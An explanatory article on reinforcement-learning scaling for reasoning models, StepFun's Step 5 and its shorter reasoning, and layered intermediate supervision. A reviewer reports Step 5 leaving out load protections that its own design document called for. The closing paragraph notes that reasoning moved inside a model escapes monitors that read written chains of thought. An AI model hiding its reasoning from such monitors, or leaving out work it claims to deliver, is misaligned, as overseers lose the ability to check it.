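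RL does not always cause this narrowing. OLMo-3, an open 7B model that had supervised training and preference training before RL, improved from 50.8% to 61.3% at pass@1 and from 78.4% to 82.8% at pass@64 during its RL stage. Zhou and Li also recovered some of the lost variety in Countdown, without losing accuracy, by blending part of the final network with its step-50 version. Losing variety matters most to a developer who can check answers automatically, as with code that has tests, because many varied attempts are then worth generating.

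### How far the curve goes

Hu and colleagues reported no sign of saturation as they added data and training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested how such curves continue in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They fitted accuracy R to RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

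R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 hours and B equal to 1, it reaches 45% at 10,000 hours, 50% at 20,000, 54% at 40,000 and about 57% at 80,000. Each doubling adds less than the one before. On OpenAI's logarithmic chart for o1, the middle of such a curve would look almost straight.

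Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a run to predict its later results, and did so successfully for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some design choices raised the model's accuracy ceiling, while many others only changed how quickly the model approached it. This is a more careful claim than "no sign of saturation", which is true of any run that stops before its gains slow. A recipe that leads early can have the lower ceiling, so a single score isn't enough to separate the ceiling from the speed of improvement. Because the curve is fitted to accuracy, a high ceiling doesn't show whether the model is reaching new solutions or repeating old ones more reliably.

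### Zhang's position on RL compute

In his Tsinghua remarks, as Zheng reported them, Zhang doesn't say how much RL compute is worth using or where its gains stop. The conclusion of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* invokes the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that methods which make good use of more computation eventually beat clever hand-made designs. It describes RL on reasoning as an early-stage scaling trend and sets out plans to add data, larger models and more test-time compute. Jiang Daxin, StepFun's chief executive, is one of Zhang's five co-authors on the paper, so the passage may reflect company strategy as much as Zhang's own view. StepFun was still following this approach in 2026, when the StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* presented a "scalable RL framework" as part of the design of a later model.

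Optimism about scaling is compatible with either side of the pass@k dispute. The paper's description of reasoning as "emergent" suggests that RL adds new ability, but some of its evidence suggests otherwise. RL on mathematics and reasoning problems raised the 32B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 55.1% to 74.4%. The model probably didn't learn that much law or biology from mathematics problems, and more likely got better at using what it already knew. A direct test would be to compare the trained models with their base models on pass@k at large k. The paper doesn't do this, but the team released the trained weights at all four sizes, so others can.

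## The limits of pretraining and the move to shorter reasoning

All of these RL runs started from a pretrained model, and extra RL seemed to help most when that model was strong. Pretraining evidently supplies much of what a model needs to reason, yet base models reason unreliably before RL.

There is no reliable record of whether Zhang thinks a larger pretrained model would reason better. The closest remark in Zheng's report of the Tsinghua conversation is about how models should represent the world. Zhang called code one way of representing the physical world, but was reluctant to believe it was the final one, since the human brain clearly doesn't understand the world by coding. He expects that a more fundamental representation exists and is also easier to learn.

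### What next-token prediction rewards

There is a simple argument that pretraining does less for reasoning than for knowledge, because authors leave out steps. A textbook may print

37 × 46 = 1,702

where a careful pupil would write

37 × 40 = 1,480; 37 × 6 = 222; 1,480 + 222 = 1,702.

Suppose writers skip the steps in 90% of such sums. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the model also learns to skip the steps 90% of the time, even when it can't do the sum in one go. Suppose it is right 2% of the time when it skips them. When it writes out the three steps, it gets each one right 95% of the time, and so the whole sum about 86% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 86%, or a little over 10%.

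The same model could score 86% by always writing out the steps. RL on final answers pushes it toward doing so, because about five in six of its correct attempts already include the steps.

A larger model would probably still do better. If its accuracy when jumping rises to 30%, its overall accuracy rises to about 36%. Accuracy would fall with size only if the larger model copied the step-skipping in its training text more faithfully than a smaller one does, without getting much better at the skipped work. That is possible, but the argument alone doesn't show that it happens.

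The Qwen scores in the previous section fit a mild version of the argument. From 7B to 32B, the base models' MATH500 score rose only four points, while the score of the versions trained with StepFun's RL recipe rose almost eleven. The larger base model seems to have had more mathematical ability than its own score showed. Skipped steps may not fully explain this, because base models also format their answers inconsistently. The base score also quadrupled between 0.5B and 7B, so it did not plateau over that range.

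### Lower loss and longer reasoning

It is easy to stretch this argument into the claim that pretraining has stopped improving. Standard scaling laws predict only a slowdown. They describe loss as a floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of compute:

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}.$$

If α is 0.05, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about a million times as much compute. If compute grows at a steady rate, loss should therefore keep falling, but by less each year. Better training data or methods could lower it further.

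A lower loss wouldn't refute the separate claim that pretraining alone does not teach long reasoning. The textbook prints only the answer, so a model can get better at jumping to it without learning to write any extra steps. When the model's accuracy on such jumps rises from 2% to 30%, its loss on "1,702" falls from 3.9 to 1.2. Finished code resembles the textbook, since programmers usually leave out their failed attempts.

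Whether the claim holds also depends on the pretraining text. A developer who adds many long worked solutions is teaching long reasoning by next-token prediction, and even ordinary base models occasionally reflect. The defensible version is that pretraining on mostly finished text doesn't teach models to reason at length reliably.

Better pretraining could also reduce the amount of written reasoning a model needs for a given problem, though it would not make the model more likely to reason at length. In the multiplication example, it would raise the 2%.

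### Why StepFun built a narrow, deep network

Zhang wanted Step 5 to do more of this unwritten reasoning. The model has about 600 billion parameters, with about 27 billion active for each token. According to Zheng, Zhang said that a narrow, deep network could in theory raise the limit on what the model can work out internally, which would shorten the written chain and lower its cost.

The width of a network is the number of values it carries for each token. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so halving the width allows about four times as many layers with the same total number of parameters. The layers run one after another, and each can build on the results of the last. A model that has to produce "1,702" straight after the equals sign must find both partial products and start adding them in a single pass through its layers. If it writes "1,480"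 first, it gets another pass, with that result already in the text.

Extra layers can replace some written steps, but not many on long problems. A 60-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 60,000 layer computations in sequence. A 120-layer network could perform as many in 500 tokens, but only 120 if it answered immediately. This fits Zhang's remark that adding depth had not really solved multi-step reasoning, though the reported remarks don't include his reasons.

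### Where the shorter answers came from

In tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, Step 5 scored 40 on a combined intelligence index, compared with 29 for Step 5 Preview, which StepFun put online in September. Weighted average output per task fell by 53%, and the cost per task through StepFun's programming interface fell by 36%. Cost probably fell less than output because customers also pay for the text a model reads, which can be a lot when it works as an agent and rereads its earlier steps. Total output across all the tests fell by only about 38%, so the savings were uneven.

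TMTPost's *实测阶跃STEP-5*, a hands-on review of the model, gives results for individual tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of programming tasks done through a command line, Step 5 scored 44.4% to Preview's 33.8% while writing 63% fewer tokens, or about 72% fewer for each task solved. The improvement in token efficiency is therefore real, at least relative to Preview, because Step 5 solved more tasks while writing less.

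Whether depth played any part is much less clear. StepFun described Step 5 as continuing Preview's architecture, according to IT Home's *阶跃星辰发布新一代旗舰模型 Step 5* (2026). If both models have essentially the same narrow, deep design, that design can't explain why one model's output is half as long as the other's.

This supports Zhang's view that much of the gain came from post-training data. The publicity around the launch had given architecture more credit. ifanr's *阶跃 Step 5 登场，实测后我发现它专治 AI「雷霆大思考」* (2026) reported that Zhu Yibo, StepFun's chief technology officer, called token efficiency one of the highest priorities in optimising the model. The article added that StepFun had relied on some "counterintuitive" choices in the underlying architecture as well as on post-training.

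Both accounts could be true. Depth may let both Preview and Step 5 use fewer tokens than a shallower network would, and comparing the two models with each other would not show that benefit. A proper test would be to train a deep network and a shallow one with the same number of active parameters, the same data and the same post-training, then count the tokens each needs to reach a given accuracy. That would be expensive at Step 5's size, and a result from two small networks might not hold at that scale.

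Token use also varies widely within a single network. Step 5 has four thinking levels, and ifanr tested each by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. The lowest level took 2,019 output tokens and the highest 8,493. The reviewer thought the lowest level's drawing was already good enough for many simple purposes. The architecture was the same each time, so a fourfold difference in tokens can come from how the model uses its layers and when it stops.

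A model may also use fewer tokens because it leaves out part of the work. TMTPost's reviewer had Step 5 build a short-video application and then sent it 500 "like" requests from 100 users, five from each. The program correctly counted 100 likes. But Step 5's design document called for caching, traffic limits and other protections against heavy load, and the code included none of them. This was only one application, and the reviewer suspected the small number of active parameters, not the short reasoning. Still, using fewer tokens is only an improvement if the model does the same job, which is hard to check on open-ended work. Step 5 ranked 14th overall on the Artificial Analysis index, so it is efficient but not the most capable model.

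### Loops and intermediate supervision

The looped design that Zhang might consider for the next model is another way to get depth. A network that passes its data through the same 20 layers six times performs 120 layer computations in sequence but stores the parameters of only 20 layers. Looping alone would not solve the problem he described with Step 5, that a network can have depth without making good use of it, so he would combine it with intermediate supervision.

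A proof by Yixiao Huang and colleagues at Berkeley and Princeton gives some reason to think that such supervision matters as much as depth. Their work has no connection with StepFun. According to Synced's *AI真能学会心算？* (2026), they trained a small transformer on a puzzle called parity. The network sees 30 inputs, each +1 or −1, and must give the product of a particular 16 of them without being told which 16.

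The puzzle is hard because changing any one of the 16 inputs reverses the answer, so a network that has found 15 of them still does no better than guessing. There are more than 145 million possible sets of 16. Ordinary gradient-based training can't learn the general puzzle from a practical number of examples when it has only the final answers to learn from.

Intermediate products make it easy. The 16 inputs multiply in pairs to give 8 products, which give 4, then 2, then the answer, so the calculation forms a tree with four levels. Huang and colleagues used a network with four layers, one for each level, and trained it as follows:

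1. The network first learned with all the intermediate products written out, as in an ordinary chain of thought.
2. The team replaced one level of the tree with zeros. The loss jumped, then fell again as the network learned to calculate those products internally.
3. They repeated this until no intermediate products remained in the text.

After four stages, the network solved every puzzle in the validation set without writing out any intermediate steps. An older method, which hides one token at a time, would have needed 15 stages. The network had enough layers for the task from the beginning, and it learned how to use them from the intermediate products. This resembles Zhang's complaint about end-to-end training.

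Parity is an artificial case, though. For the proof, the team also fixed part of the network's weights in advance and preset gates that open each layer only at the positions for its own level of the tree. Ordinary questions don't come divided into levels, and Synced names the choice of stages as the main difficulty in applying the method to real language models. DeepSeek had a similar problem with process reward models because it found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Zhang's proposal would face the same problem unless the supervision can come from something other than recognisable steps.

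The long reasoning that models already write is one obvious source of steps. In the parity experiment, the network learned to calculate internally by first learning to write out the steps. Similarly, RL on final answers could train a language model to produce long solutions, and later training could move the routine parts into the network's internal computation. Zhang has not proposed this in his reported remarks, and it is unclear how much of a solution thousands of tokens long would fit in a network of practical depth.

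At Tsinghua, Zhang took the position that reasoning should be as short as possible without losing ability, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily better. This is compatible with o1's charts, where accuracy rises with test-time compute, because a developer can try to reach the same accuracy with less compute. It is harder to reconcile with treating a growing chain of thought as a sign of progress in itself. Step 5 still reasons in writing, and its shorter chains aren't yet evidence that it does the missing steps internally, because depth hasn't been shown to cause the shortening. Post-training may simply have taught it to leave out repetition and pointless checks.

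If the steps do move inside the model, researchers who monitor models by reading their reasoning can no longer read those steps. They can spot the mistake in "17 × 4 = 58" only if the model writes it down. Nothing in Zheng's report suggests that Zhang raised this concern at Tsinghua. Huang and colleagues could still see their network's hidden steps in its attention patterns, which showed each layer attending to the right pairs of products, but they knew where to look because they had drawn the tree themselves.
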